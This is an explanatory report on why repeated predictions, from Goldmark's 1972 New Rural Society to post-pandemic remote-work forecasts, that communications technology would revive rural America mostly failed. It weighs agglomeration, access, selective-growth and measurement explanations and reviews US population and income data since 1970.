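# Why predictions that technology would revive rural regions repeatedly failed

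## The prediction and four explanations of its failure

Since the early 1970s, engineers, government agencies, politicians and journalists have predicted that communications technology would bring people and work back to the countryside. They made much the same argument about each new technology, from satellites and cable television to computers, the internet and video calls. They reasoned that distance from a city would stop being a handicap once people could reach colleagues and customers from anywhere, and that many people would rather live in a small town. In most rural places this did not happen. Some did grow, though, and *Rural America at a Glance* (Farrigan, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) reports that US rural counties as a group have gained people since 2021. Researchers still disagree about why the forecasts mostly failed, and the answer matters for forecasting where the economic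 gains from advanced artificial intelligence will land. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, so the American definitions come first.

### What counts as rural, and as revival

The US government has two main definitions of rural. The Census Bureau goes by density. It treats a built-up area as urban if it has at least 5,000 people or 2,000 homes, and everywhere else as rural. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal statistical standards, classifies whole counties. A metropolitan area consists of one or more central counties with an urban area of at least 50,000 people, plus any outlying county where at least 25 percent of workers commute to the central counties or residents of the central counties fill at least 25 percent of jobs. Every other county is nonmetropolitan.

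The choice of definition greatly changes the count. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, 46 million Americans lived in nonmetropolitan counties in 2020, while 66 million lived in rural areas as the Census Bureau defines them. More than half of those 66 million lived in metropolitan counties. Economists and demographers mostly use the county definition because population, employment and income estimates are available for every county every year. From here on, "rural" and "nonmetropolitan" mean the same thing.

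Every ten years, after the census, the Office of Management and Budget reclassifies rural counties as metropolitan if they have grown enough or if enough of their residents now commute to a city. It also reclassifies some metropolitan counties as rural.

"Rural decline" usually refers to the symptoms listed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Rural America at the Crossroads* (1991), a study by Congress's technology advisers: falling relative incomes, high unemployment, low participation in the workforce, and talented people leaving. Demographers use a narrower term, depopulation, which *Rural Depopulation*, an article on county populations over the past century, defines as chronic population loss that keeps a county from regaining its earlier peak.

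Revival here means a lasting rise in a rural area's population, its jobs or its income relative to cities. Population change has two parts:

population change = (births − deaths) + (arrivals − departures)

The first bracket is natural change and the second is net migration. A county with many retirees can attract newcomers every year and still shrink. Population, jobs and incomes can also move in different directions. Between 2014 and 2024, according to Farrigan and colleagues, the number of rural residents aged 25 to 54 fell by about 441,000, while the number in that age group with jobs rose by about 464,000. Rural household incomes also rose after inflation over roughly the same years, but the gap with metropolitan incomes widened. The prediction that technology will revive rural America could therefore be true or false on the same facts, depending on which measure the forecaster had in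 mind.

### The steps the forecasters assumed

The forecasts relied on a chain of four steps. A network reaches the countryside. It lets people do work there that they could once do only in a city. Firms and workers, now free to choose their location, move to rural towns. Their spending then supports shops, schools and clinics, which makes the towns more attractive to newcomers.

The engineer Peter Goldmark made nearly all of this prediction in 1972. In *Communications for Improved Quality of Life*, he described a federally funded project that would use business communication systems to induce companies to move operations into "truly rural towns rather than into suburbs." He thought a job might not be enough to draw people out of a city, so he also proposed satellite links that would carry live plays, operas and concerts to big screens in small-town theaters. The spending step appears in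 the 1991 study for Congress, in which the Office of Technology Assessment listed the standard assumptions behind rural business development. One was that the effects of new business activity "will multiply throughout the community." *Rural regions of the future*, published after the first pandemic lockdowns by the OECD, a policy organization of mostly rich countries, follows the same order: digital technology lowers the cost of moving people and goods, location matters less to workers and businesses, and rural areas become more attractive to both. It adds two conditions, good broadband and a skilled workforce.

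Each step sounds likely on its own, but the forecast is right only if all four happen. If each step had a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent.

Some of the steps can also have the opposite of the predicted effect. The Office of Technology Assessment compared two companies. Edward D. Jones & Co., a stockbroker, used a satellite network to run nearly 1,600 small offices, mainly in rural communities and towns of under 20,000 people, bringing a city service to the countryside. Wal-Mart used similar satellite equipment to coordinate purchasing nationally. It undersold local shops and left empty storefronts, and its revenues went to headquarters instead of circulating in town. Both networks worked, but only Edward D. Jones's plausibly helped the local economy. None of the four usual explanations of the failed forecasts directly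 addresses the Wal-Mart case.

### Four explanations

**Agglomeration.** Many economists who study cities think the forecasters misjudged why people and firms gather in them. Firms and workers near one another are more productive and better paid, an advantage called agglomeration economies. Cheap communication does not remove this advantage. *People and social interaction, not technology, is the key to the future*, an essay on the urban policy website City Observatory, quotes the economist Robert Lucas, who asked in the 1980s what people could be paying Manhattan rents for, "if not for being near other people?" It argues that a technology available everywhere gives nobody a reason to prefer one place to another. Time and the chance to meet remain scarce, and both are easier to find in a city.

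The dispute is over whether communications technology is a substitute for nearness, replacing meetings in person, or a complement to it, making meetings more frequent or more valuable. *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, a 1996 economics paper by Gaspar and Glaeser, describes both effects. Some relationships that used to need a meeting move onto the telephone or the screen, but people also keep up more contacts than before, and many of those lead to meetings. The paper's evidence suggested that the technology was a complement, "or at least not a strong substitute." Glaeser's *City Air Still Makes You Free* (2011) makes the stronger claim that electronic media were making cities more important. On this view, people don't move to small towns because, although they could do their work there, they would do it less well or for less money.

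**Access.** Others think the forecast was never properly tested, because the network came late or slowly, or reached people who had not learned to use it. TVA Rural Studies' *Rural America at the Crossroads* records a November 1996 conference that revisited the 1991 study of the same title. Two of the experts who wrote papers for the conference expected rural areas to wait 10 to 20 years for advanced services, and a third expected 5 to 10. Wiring a sparsely populated area for broadband, an always-on connection much faster than dial-up, would cost $2,000 to $5,000 per subscriber, and the big telephone companies earned more in cities. High Country News' *The information dirt road* reports that a group of rural governments and businesses in the West complained that, a year after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996, large corporations were competing for the metropolitan market and neglecting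 rural needs.

The other half of the argument is about skills. A rural businessman told the Office of Technology Assessment that he ran his business "on a shoestring," kept the books and swept the floor, and had no time to learn about using communications strategically. If this explanation is right, the chain fails either at the start or after the network arrives but before anyone works differently because of it.

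The access explanation is weak because the standard for good access keeps rising. In 1996 the experts wanted rural telephone lines good enough for 28,800 bits per second as a first step. By around 2020 the OECD was describing anything under 20 million bits per second, about 700 times faster, as too slow for many uses. Rural networks can therefore improve enormously and still be behind. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly wrote that a community's needs depend on what its competitors have. That is probably true, but it lets defenders of the forecasts blame any failure on poor access. The explanation is testable only if someone says in advance how much access would be enough.

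**Selective growth.** A third group finds common features among the rural places that did well. *Natural Amenities Drive Rural Population Change* (McGranahan 1999) scored rural counties on climate, topography and water area. Between 1970 and 1996 the population of the low-scoring counties grew by 1 percent on average, and that of the high-scoring ones by 120 percent. Location also matters. *Rural Depopulation* classes 46 percent of remote rural counties as depopulating but only 24 percent of those next to a metropolitan area. A defender of the forecasts can say that the chain holds, that the people it frees to move choose mountains, lakes and towns within reach of a city, and that the mistake was to promise the same thing to every county.

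Most of the years McGranahan studied came before ordinary households had the internet, and a retired couple does not need a network to move to a lake. Scenery may have drawn people without any help from technology. If so, the growth was real but does not support the forecasts. Counting it as support would require some evidence that scenic places grew faster once they had good connections, or that the newcomers were still working for employers elsewhere.

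**Measurement.** The last explanation is that the way rural areas are measured makes the failure look worse than it was. In the Carsey School of Public Policy's *Is Rural America Failing or Succeeding?*, the demographers Kenneth Johnson and Daniel Lichter point out that 753 counties, now home to 71 million people, have been reclassified from rural to metropolitan since 1970. These were mostly counties that grew, so the ones still classified as rural are those that did not grow enough to be reclassified.

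A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Take ten rural counties of 30,000 people each. Over some decades, two of them double to 60,000 and become metropolitan, while the other eight shrink to 29,000. The combined population of the ten counties grows from 300,000 to 352,000, or 17 percent. The official rural population, which now leaves out the two that grew, falls from 300,000 to 232,000, or 23 percent. A researcher who follows only the eight that stayed rural finds a fall of about 3 percent. Reclassification distorts income comparisons in the same way, since the counties that become metropolitan tend to be richer and better educated.

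Johnson and Lichter accept that some rural decline is real. They are much less hopeful about remote, thinly populated counties, and The Rural Blog (2019), reporting on an earlier version of the research, quotes its conclusion that the shrinking rural share of the population now also reflects a real "loss of demographic vitality." Reclassified growth may also give the forecasters only limited support. Many of the reclassified counties lie on the edge of an expanding metropolitan area, and Goldmark had explicitly excluded suburbs. A farming county that fills up with commuters has grown because a city is near, which is closer to what the agglomeration economists would expect. The measurement explanation therefore does not identify a failed step in the chain. It reduces the apparent size of the failure, but by less than the raw count of 753 counties suggests.

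### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations can be partly true, and the history of a single town will usually fit several of them. If a remote farming town gets fast internet in 2010 and keeps shrinking, an agglomeration economist will say that being near a city was worth more than the connection. Someone who blames access will say that the connection came fifteen years late and nobody trained the local firms. A third person will say that the town lacks natural attractions, such as a lake. Telling the explanations apart requires comparisons for which they predict different results.

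The access explanation can be tested by comparing rural places that got good networks early, along with training, with similar places that did not. If access was the obstacle, the connected places should gain more people or jobs than the others, and the gap between country and city should narrow as coverage spreads. If they gain nothing, agglomeration looks more likely, especially if city firms got more out of the same technology. Early use alone is weak evidence for either explanation. Jed Kolko, then studying economics at Harvard, reported in the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997) that e-mail was most common in the largest cities, even allowing for education. This suggests that e-mail complements city life, since a substitute should catch on first where distance is the biggest obstacle. But from 1985 to 1993, the industries that used e-mail had been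 moving jobs from large cities to smaller ones, though not to rural areas. Kolko's explanation was that people hear about any new technology first in cities, even one that may later weaken cities.

If growth is selective, the average effect should be small but vary widely between places. A study that finds no effect of broadband on the typical rural county could miss gains in scenic counties and losses in farming ones, so its results need to be broken down by type of county. The measurement explanation is the easiest to check. Researchers recount using the county boundaries from a starting year and see how much of the decline remains.

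The access comparison is hard to make because telephone and cable companies build first where they expect customers, so a town that got broadband early may have been growing already. Researchers have three main ways to deal with this problem.

*Difference in differences* compares the change in places that got the technology with the change over the same years in places that did not. If jobs grew 5 percent in the connected towns and 3 percent in the others, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points, provided that jobs in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the technology.

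*Synthetic control* suits a single town or region. The researcher compares it with a weighted average of untreated places, chosen to match the town or region's past, and takes the later gap between them as the effect.

An *instrumental variable* affects whether a place gets the technology but influences the outcome in no other way. Rough terrain, which makes cable expensive to lay, is a natural candidate, but it is risky here because topography is also part of McGranahan's index of what draws people to the countryside.

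All three designs compare places with one another, so a town can appear to gain when it has only taken jobs from its neighbors. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the same warning about towns that compete for firms, since the activity they attract could usually have happened elsewhere.

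## Dated forecasts from 1972 to the pandemic

Goldmark attached a number and a deadline to his plan. Most later forecasters gave neither, and several of the most famous wrote about offices and commuting but hardly mentioned the countryside.

### Goldmark's New Rural Society

Goldmark ran the research laboratories of the broadcaster CBS, where he worked on color television and the long-playing record, until he retired at the end of 1971 and started his own company. He also chaired a National Academy of Engineering panel on urban communications, which several federal agencies funded. In June 1971 the panel proposed 19 pilot projects. One became the New Rural Society, which Fairfield University in Connecticut ran under a contract with the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

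Goldmark blamed crime, pollution and much else on crowding, since 80 percent of Americans lived on less than 10 percent of the land. He wanted to make rural areas attractive enough that 100 million Americans would stay or move there within 25 years, by 1997. He proposed enlarging 3,000 existing communities of 5,000 to 100,000 people, where most residents would walk or cycle to work. An even split would have added about 33,000 people to each, so the smallest would have had to grow more than sixfold. He preferred this to building new towns because, he wrote, developers tended to put them too close to big cities, and housing 100 million people that way would have meant finishing a town every third day until the end of the century.

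The budget was tiny compared with the goal. According to Freeze's *Peter C. Goldmark* (2001), the housing department gave more than $700,000, the Department of Transportation gave $150,000, and the National Science Foundation also contributed. The two known sums come to about a cent for each person Goldmark hoped to keep in the countryside or attract to it. The grants paid for research, and he seems to have expected companies and towns to act on the results.

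Most of the research took place in the Windham region of northeastern Connecticut. Goldmark thought people stayed in cities because rural areas lacked jobs, good schools and clinics, and entertainment, and the team studied each of these. The team found that the region had two-thirds as many doctors per resident as the country as a whole, and that they were overworked. A quarter of the region's commuters would have preferred a job nearby, so a company moving there would have had a pool of skilled workers.

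The team also studied why most businesses did not move out of cities. Managers thought that a rural site would lack communications facilities, and they feared losing personal contacts. A better network could address the first worry, which is the obstacle that the access explanation stresses. The second worry is the agglomeration explanation, and Goldmark's own researchers recorded it in 1973. To find out how much contact an office needed, the researchers logged its meetings, letters and telephone calls and looked for departments that could work at a distance.

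Video links were still crude, so the team concentrated on sound and built a conferencing system with a stereo effect that held up wherever the listener sat. It then ran a two-day trial over microwave links between Hartford and Willimantic, a town in the Windham region, to demonstrate that audio and video conferences could replace some travel. The equipment worked, but the trial was too short to show whether a company would move its staff to Willimantic, or whether staff would stay there once the novelty had gone. Goldmark routinely said that he did not deny the importance of meeting face to face.

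By 1976 the work had shifted from trials toward modeling. A report to the Department of Transportation used an economic forecasting model to estimate how investment in roads and communications would affect Pitt County, North Carolina, and Indiana County, Pennsylvania. Goldmark died in a car accident in 1977, and colleagues told Freeze that the project petered out without him. Freeze names no company that relocated because of the project, though she had not yet seen its archives when she wrote.

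About 46.2 million people lived in nonmetropolitan counties in 2024, 27 years after Goldmark's deadline and less than half his target of 100 million. This comparison is too harsh, because a metropolitan area needs an urban core of only 50,000 people. Goldmark's larger towns were already big enough to anchor one, and any smaller town that grew as he hoped could have stopped being counted as rural. Adding the 71 million people in counties reclassified since 1970 brings the total to about 117 million, so he appears to have beaten his target, though late.

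That figure overstates his success because it includes commuter suburbs, which Goldmark had ruled out. Scoring the forecast fairly would require a list of his 3,000 towns and a count of the people in each who neither commute to a big city nor live in its suburbs. Without the list, the safest conclusion is that he missed by a wide margin.

### Telecommuting and the electronic cottage

Rural America grew anyway for a few years in the 1970s. *The Feasibility and Value of Broadband Communications in Rural Areas* (1976), an Office of Technology Assessment staff study for the Senate agriculture committee, noted that population and the economy had grown faster in rural than in urban areas since 1970, with a net 1.6 million people moving out of urban areas. The staff attributed this growth to factories moving to rural areas, service businesses following them, and many people preferring to live there.

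New communications technology could not have caused much of this, because rural areas had hardly any of it. "Broadband" then meant systems such as two-way cable television and microwave links. A 1975 survey of 644 cable operators found only 31 that leased channels for anything besides entertainment, and no system in the country offered outlying rural areas the full range of services. Cable usually lost money where fewer than 30 to 40 households per mile would subscribe. Goldmark reviewed a draft of the study, so he presumably knew this. On the evidence available in 1976, his forecast was right about the direction of change but wrong about its cause.

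The staff did not predict that the growth would last. They thought rural networks might cover their costs if schools, clinics and businesses shared the expense with television viewers, as planners in Trempealeau County, Wisconsin, intended. Eight schools there were each to pay $9,000 a year. The staff wanted four such systems tested, at about $1.8 million a year for five years, before the government committed to anything larger.

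Jack Nilles, the engineer who coined the word "telecommuting", often appears in histories of these forecasts, but his research in the 1970s concerned traffic and fuel. According to Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980), Nilles's team studied 2,048 employees of a Los Angeles insurance company who traveled an average of 21.4 miles a day to and from work. The team estimated the cost of moving their jobs to offices near their homes, a plan under which the workers would have stayed in Los Angeles. It also calculated in retrospect that if 12 to 14 percent of urban commuting had given way to telecommuting in 1975, the United States would not have needed to import any gasoline.

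Alvin Toffler's book introduced most people to the idea of the "electronic cottage", a home where someone does an office job on a computer terminal. He wrote that the new system "could shift literally millions of jobs" into homes. He quoted managers who thought much of their staff could already make the change, and from one manager's estimates he calculated that 35 to 50 percent of the workers at a Hewlett-Packard plant in Colorado could do most of their work at home. These were guesses about what the equipment allowed, not about whether the company or its workers would want the change.

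Toffler himself listed the objections to working from home, including distracting children, suspicious bosses and the need for trust. He accepted that some work, especially making deals, required people to be together, and quoted an investment executive who said, "We all need to be within a thousand feet of one another." His best-known number comes from his claim that if 10 to 20 percent of workers began working from home over the next 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities and families would change almost beyond recognition. He added that nobody could know whether working from home would become normal.

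He was firmer about costs. The price of commuting was rising and the price of telecommunications was falling, so "at some point the curves must cross." For most American commuters they surely have, since a home internet connection costs much less than driving to work every day. Yet most people went on commuting. His argument compared the cost of a trip with the cost of a call but left out what workers gain from being at the office. Agglomeration economists think those gains keep cities together.

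Toffler mentioned the "de-urbanization of production" and the new appeal of small towns, but a return to the countryside was not his main forecast. He also predicted that people who worked at home would no longer have to move whenever they changed jobs. If he was right, telework would reduce migration, which would help a rural town keep its young people but do little to bring in new ones.

Others gave earlier dates. Harvey Poppel, a consultant whom Toffler quoted, thought communications would be good enough by the 1990s to encourage widespread working from home. The Los Angeles Times' *New Technology Opens Door for More Workers to Stay at Home* quotes Toffler in 1988 as saying that the number of people working at home was already "vastly greater" than he had imagined, though he did not mean they had left the city.

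### The information highway and its doubters

By the 1990s, the forecasts were about the internet, then often called the information highway. In April 1991, the Office of Technology Assessment finished its second study of rural networks, which Congress's Joint Economic Committee and two senators had requested. According to the study's hopeful foreword, rural businesses could now reach other businesses and major markets as easily as urban businesses could.

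The next chapter is much more careful. It reports skeptics' view that networks "work in two directions" and could undermine rural economies as well as strengthen them. It describes the technology as "certainly not 'the' solution" and notes past cases in which it had left rural communities worse off. The staff also expected advanced equipment to reach rural places well after cities, because vendors preferred large business customers. One of the study's few strong forecasts was that communities and businesses with limited access to the technology were unlikely to survive. The staff gave no date and did not define survival.

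The study's remedy was the Rural Area Network, a shared system that would link a town's businesses, schools, clinics and local government offices so that they could afford better equipment together. Digital radio could make such networks cheaper, at about $3,000 per subscriber compared with roughly $10,000 for copper wire. Much like the 1976 staff, the 1991 staff thought technology would help only where a town organized itself to use it, and their claims were mostly about what could happen under the right policy.

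Popular writers were bolder. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements about the future of networks, made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. In one, from a 1991 *Whole Earth Review* article, Roger Karraker quoted the technology writer George Gilder. Once every home had a "telecomputer" on a fiber network, Gilder asked, "why would anyone commute?" In the passage as Elon University reproduces it, Karraker himself wrote that data links "could allow rural telecommuting" and so end two centuries of talented people leaving for the cities.

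Three years later, Gilder made the forecast in his own words, writing in *National Review* that "great cities will hollow out" as their best and brightest people retreat to "rural redoubts" and deal with the world from there. The passage, as quoted in the Elon University entry, contains no "if" or "could" and gives no date. It is the plainest prediction of a move to the country among the 1990s forecasts covered here, but it is about an elite. A few thousand rich investors moving to Montana would fit the second half of the sentence but would do little to empty New York.

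In 1994, the architect Michael Pittas predicted that telecommuting would turn downtown office districts into "dinosaurs" within a decade or two, or by 2014 at the latest (Marshall 2007, *The Computer And The City*). He was wrong, at least about the strongest cities. But his forecast was about downtowns, and offices that left them could have moved to the suburbs rather than to rural regions.

Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead* (1995) contains two very different passages that look like forecasts of rural growth. In the first, which Elon University quotes from page 155, Gates wrote that if the information highway encouraged people to leave city centers, companies would have to get better at working with distant staff. This "could set off a positive-feedback cycle, encouraging rural living," in which each worker who left would make it easier for the next to go. The claim depends on two conditions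 and gives no date.

In the second passage, more than a hundred pages later, Gates expected network companies to run fiber to remote areas with high incomes, and attractive rural communities to try to attract sophisticated city people. He called this the "Aspen-ization" of parts of the country, after the Colorado ski resort. He also expected that urban areas as a whole would tend to get connected before rural ones. Elon University has both remarks in a single entry. In them, Gates anticipated two of the four explanations for why the general forecast would fail, namely that access would come late and that growth would go to a few pretty and prosperous places.

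In *The Death of Distance* (1997), the journalist Frances Cairncross predicted that location would no longer determine most business decisions, because companies could put any work done on a screen wherever they found the best bargain in skills and productivity. The title made the book a standard example of a failed forecast. But Cairncross also predicted that cities would revive as centers of entertainment and culture, so the book is a poor example of a forecast that Americans would leave them.

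Several people at the time predicted that cities would be fine. William J. Mitchell, dean of architecture at MIT, asked in *City of Bits* whether Paris had something that no electronic presence could match. He thought most people would bet on the great cities to adapt, as they had adapted to factories and cars. Mitchell wrote that people would still care where they were and would "still want company." In a passage that Elon University dates to 1994, he also thought that cities and towns would probably find ways to regroup homes and workplaces into small neighborhoods, urban and rural, with good links to the wider world.

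The computer scientist David Gelernter was blunter in a 1995 *City Journal* article attacking a recent essay by Esther Dyson, Gilder, George Keyworth and Toffler. They had written that networks would let people live farther from crowded or dangerous cities. Gelernter agreed that this was true "up to a point", as it had been of railroads, telephones, airplanes and highways. But he argued that people loved the excitement and anonymity of crowds and would always seek them out. He wrote that the city would never be obsolete unless "sheer rot" drove people away.

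Mitchell and Gelernter relied on what people like, but economists had a different reason to doubt the forecasts. On September 5, 1996, Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, sent the abstract of Gaspar and Glaeser's paper to an internet mailing list with a short note. Hanson (1996), in *Econ of Etalk and Cities*, called the paper a "rare find" and thought that better electronic links might well draw more people into cities, contrary to what many expected. His reason came from Gaspar and Glaeser's model, in which easier contact can lead to more meetings. The forecast of growing cities was therefore circulating while the opposite, popular forecast was at its height, although Hanson's note probably reached far fewer people than Gilder did.

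### Forecasts after 2020

In the 2000s, hopes for rural revival shifted from the information highway to broadband. Alter, Bridger and colleagues (2007) called broadband "a Key to a Vibrant Rural America" in the subtitle of *Getting Connected* and asked governments to provide loans and grants for shared networks. Toffler's ideas came back into fashion after the pandemic sent office workers home in 2020.

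Planet Money's *Why The City Will Survive The Age Of Pandemics And Remote Work*, a 2021 newsletter from the American public broadcaster NPR, reports that Toffler's forecast had long looked wrong and Glaeser seemed to have won the argument. Glaeser still expected big cities to survive, particularly because young people like them, but he thought video calls could lead more programmers and entrepreneurs to live in places such as Honolulu, Aspen and Texas and go to a local office a few days a week. He thought some downtown office buildings would stay partly empty or become apartments, and the most expensive cities might become grittier and cheaper.

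None of that amounts to a rural revival. Honolulu is a big city, most Texans live in metropolitan areas, and Glaeser's professionals still need an office within reach. Aspen is the only rural place on his list, and Gates had also used it as his example in 1995. The OECD's forecast after the first lockdowns was closer to Goldmark's, since it concerned rural areas in general.

### Which forecasts can fail

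The table lists the forecasts by date. A result of "cannot fail" means no outcome would have contradicted the forecast. Results about cities and commuting run to 2020 unless the entry gives another year, because the pandemic changed working habits quickly.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Horizon | Can anyone check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldmark, 1972 | Rural towns must keep or attract 100 million people | 1997 | Mostly, but he did not list the towns | Missed, unless suburbs count |
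| Nilles, 1970s | Replacing 12 to 14 percent of urban commuting would have ended gasoline imports | None (a sum for 1975) | Only the arithmetic | Not a forecast |
| Toffler, 1980 | Millions of jobs could move into homes; a 10 to 20 percent shift would transform cities | 2000 to 2010 | The share yes, the transformation hardly | Share not reached by 2010 |
| Poppel, about 1980 | Communications will encourage widespread home working | 1990s | Only if "widespread" has a number | Home working stayed a minority habit |
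| Office of Technology Assessment, 1991 | Networks could help or harm rural economies | None | No | Cannot fail |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1991 | Rural areas will probably get advanced networks well after cities | None | Yes | Right |
| Karraker, 1991 | Rural telecommuting could end the brain drain | None | No | Cannot fail |
| Gilder, 1991 | Nobody would have reason to commute once every home had fiber and a telecomputer | When the condition holds | Partly | Most people still commuted |
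| Gilder, 1994 | Great cities will hollow out as talent leaves for the country | None | Only if someone adds a date | Wrong |
| Pittas, 1994 | Downtown office districts will become "dinosaurs" | 2004 to 2014 | Yes | Wrong |
| Mitchell, 1994 | Great cities will adapt | None | Loosely | Right |
| Gates, 1995 | Dispersal could start a cycle that encourages rural living | None | No | Cannot fail |
| Gates, 1995 | Cities will tend to get connections first; attractive rural places will court city people | None | Yes | Right on the first, and on the second for some places |
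| Gelernter, 1995 | The city will never be obsolete unless rot drives people out | None | Loosely | Right |
| Hanson, 1996 | Electronic communication may well concentrate people in cities | None | Weakly, because of "may" | Right about the largest, best-educated cities |
| Cairncross, 1997 | Location will stop being decisive for most business decisions | None | Partly | Wrong for much skilled work |
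| OECD, after the first lockdowns | Rural areas with broadband and skills will attract more workers and firms | None | Only place by place | Open |
| Glaeser, 2021 | Big cities will survive; more professionals will work from other attractive places | None | The first part yes | Big cities have survived |

Very few rows contain both a date and a claim about rural areas. Only Goldmark's also has a number, and it was a target. He said the plan "must" make rural life attractive to 100 million people. Missing that target would be a failure of planning, but whether it would also be a failed forecast depends on how likely he thought success was, and he did not give odds.

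Forecasts worded with "could" are harder to grade. The Brier score, a common grading method, takes the forecaster's probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. Suppose that rural telecommuting did not end the brain drain. If Karraker's "could" meant a 20 percent chance, the score is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, which is very good. If it meant 80 percent, the score is 0.64, which is terrible. Nobody knows which he meant, so a critic can make the same sentence look sensible or foolish.

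Retellings tend to make these forecasts sound more certain and more sweeping. Toffler wrote that our biggest office towers "may, within our lifetimes, stand half empty." In Planet Money's version, skyscrapers "would be reduced to" ghostly warehouses, and most of humanity would leave its factories and offices. Toffler had written of "millions of jobs," which is a small part of humanity. A reader who knew only the summary would count the forecast as a clear failure, though Toffler had called it a possibility, "a plausibility, perhaps."

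Toffler hedged in one paragraph, but he still encouraged readers to expect a shift to home working. He spent a whole chapter, "The Electronic Cottage," on the forces pushing work into the home, and wrote that people were "about to revolutionize our homes." He probably thought it more likely than not that home working would grow a lot, but was unsure how far.

The statements with "will" or "never" are easier to grade. Gilder was wrong that great cities would hollow out, and so was Pittas that downtowns would become dinosaurs, while the expectations of Gates about wiring, and of Mitchell and Gelernter about cities, proved correct. Predicting that large cities would survive took little insight, though, because they had survived every earlier technology. Gelernter also allowed for an exception in case of "sheer rot." Nor does the cities' survival prove that the love of crowds was the reason,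 since high pay in cities would have produced the same result.

### The trouble with famous forecasts

Most lists of old predictions are meant to amuse. One in New Statesman (2016) included a plainly playful remark from 1995 by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, who looked forward to the day his daughter would find a rolled-up color screen in her cereal packet. The magazine then sent readers to Elon University's database for more "weird and wonderful" examples. Anyone who collects forecasts this way will find that forecasters are usually wrong, because such lists leave out dull, accurate statements like Gates's remark about urban connections.

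Suppose 100 people wrote about cities and computers in 1994, and 20 predicted that cities would empty while 80 predicted that they would change a little. If journalists 25 years later remember nine forecasts from the first group and one from the second, 90 percent of the remembered forecasts were wrong, compared with 20 percent of all the forecasts. The table above has some of this bias because it lists the names that historians and journalists repeat, although the doubters it includes partly correct for it.

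Elon University's database is the best available source of predictions from the early 1990s. Janna Anderson, a professor there, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates and funding from Pew Research. According to the university, they spent a month identifying 200 "internet personalities" and eight months searching for their names in books, periodicals, newspapers and search engines. They also took predictions from anyone else they came across, and drew on nearly 500 publications in all.

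The database is useful for finding doubters. It includes Gelernter and Mitchell alongside Gilder, and gives a long passage around each quotation and the name of the original publication. A researcher could draw entries at random from its telecommuting category, have two people mark each one "will" or "could" without knowing who wrote it, and count how many mentioned rural areas. The database also includes less famous people, such as the early web diarist Justin Hall, who wrote in a 1995 essay in Elon University's collection that computers "could promote deurbanization."

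Elon University's collection of predictions isn't a random sample of opinion, and its compilers don't claim it is. They started from 200 well-known names, which favors people who already had an audience. The university acknowledges that Gates and the MIT technologist Nicholas Negroponte appear slightly too often because both wrote whole books of predictions. Its list of cue words for spotting a prediction gives "will" and its derivations as the most common, so a researcher scanning for them would more easily miss a cautious "might." People who expected the internet to have no effect on where anyone lived also had little reason to write about it.

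The compilers did not grade the predictions either, writing that it was too soon to judge most of them. Nine years later WRAL TechWire's *What happens when one holds a mirror to how humanity communicates?* (2012) reported that the project's researchers had found most predictions of the past 20 years "prescient and quite accurate", with few mistakes among those from the early 1990s. That may be right for the collection as a whole, which includes many statements about electronic mail, shopping and news, but it is little evidence about the handful on rural towns. Nobody can check the finding without published scores for each entry.

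The Elon University entry for the 1991 article opens with a summary that names Karraker as the predictor but contains Gilder's question about commuting. Karraker's own sentence, about ending the brain drain from the countryside, appears only in the longer passage below, so anyone skimming the summaries for the word "rural" would miss it.

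## Population and income statistics since 1970

The rural population grew in four of the five decades between 1970 and 2020, and it has grown since. But the number of Americans living in rural counties fell from about 53.8 million in 1996 to 46.3 million in 2025, because the government keeps reclassifying growing counties as metropolitan. Anyone judging the forecasts by population has to choose between these two measures.

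### Three upturns and one decade of loss

For most of the twentieth century, more people left rural America than moved there. Johnson and Beale (1998), in *The Rural Rebound*, date the first reversal to the 1970s, when the rural population grew 14 percent and more people moved in than left. Some scholars had dismissed this growth as a fluke.

During the 1980s, more people moved out of rural areas than into them. A farm crisis lasted from 1980 to 1986, and textile mills and other rural factories closed. The total rural population still rose slightly because births outnumbered deaths by more than the net loss from migration.

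Between 1990 and 1996 the rural population grew by nearly 3 million, or 5.9 percent. Migration added 3.6 percent to the rural population and 1.8 percent to the metropolitan population. Jobs also grew faster in rural areas in the first half of the 1990s. In 1998 the forecasts looked correct on two of the three measures of revival, population and jobs.

Johnson and Beale gave communications technology part of the credit. They wrote that fax machines, satellites and the internet, along with better highways and overnight parcel delivery, had reduced the "friction of distance". They mentioned computer consultants and editors who had taken their work to the country, but did not say how many there were.

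Most of the counties they described grew for other reasons. Dickinson County, Kansas, lost 6 percent of its people in the 1980s and gained 5 percent between 1990 and 1996, helped by a new candy factory with about 600 workers. Mercer County, Missouri, shrank from 14,700 people in 1900 to 3,700 in 1990, then grew 7.5 percent after a pork company set up there. In Lake County, Tennessee, a state prison brought 350 jobs and more than 1,000 inmates, whom the census counts as residents. More than 50 of the rebounding counties had benefited from the boom in prison building.

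Johnson and Beale thought the rebound might last a long time, partly because the revolution in communications was unlikely to reverse, though they added that it was too soon to tell. Communications did keep improving, but that was not enough to keep the rebound going. The 2010s, when smartphones and faster broadband spread, were the only decade in which rural counties lost population overall, according to the 2024 edition of the annual report by Farrigan and colleagues.

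### The growth since 2021

Rural areas had roughly stopped losing people to migration before the pandemic. According to DTN's *Population Decline in Rural America Is Reversing* (2026), net migration to rural areas was near zero from 2017 to 2020, then rose to 0.47 percent of the population in a single year.

Migration is now the only source of rural population growth, because deaths have outnumbered births since 2017. From 2020 to 2024, migration added 974,379 people, about 69 percent of them from elsewhere in the United States, while deaths exceeded births by 563,550, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural county population growth has continued in recent years*.

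Part of this natural decrease is a delayed result of earlier migration. A county whose young adults left in the 1980s has fewer parents and grandparents today, and so fewer births. The rural population aged 15 to 64 fell from over 30 million in 2010 to about 28 million in 2023, while the number aged 65 and over rose from 7.4 million to 9.7 million. Even if people returned to the countryside as forecast, they would have to offset the effects of decades of out-migration.

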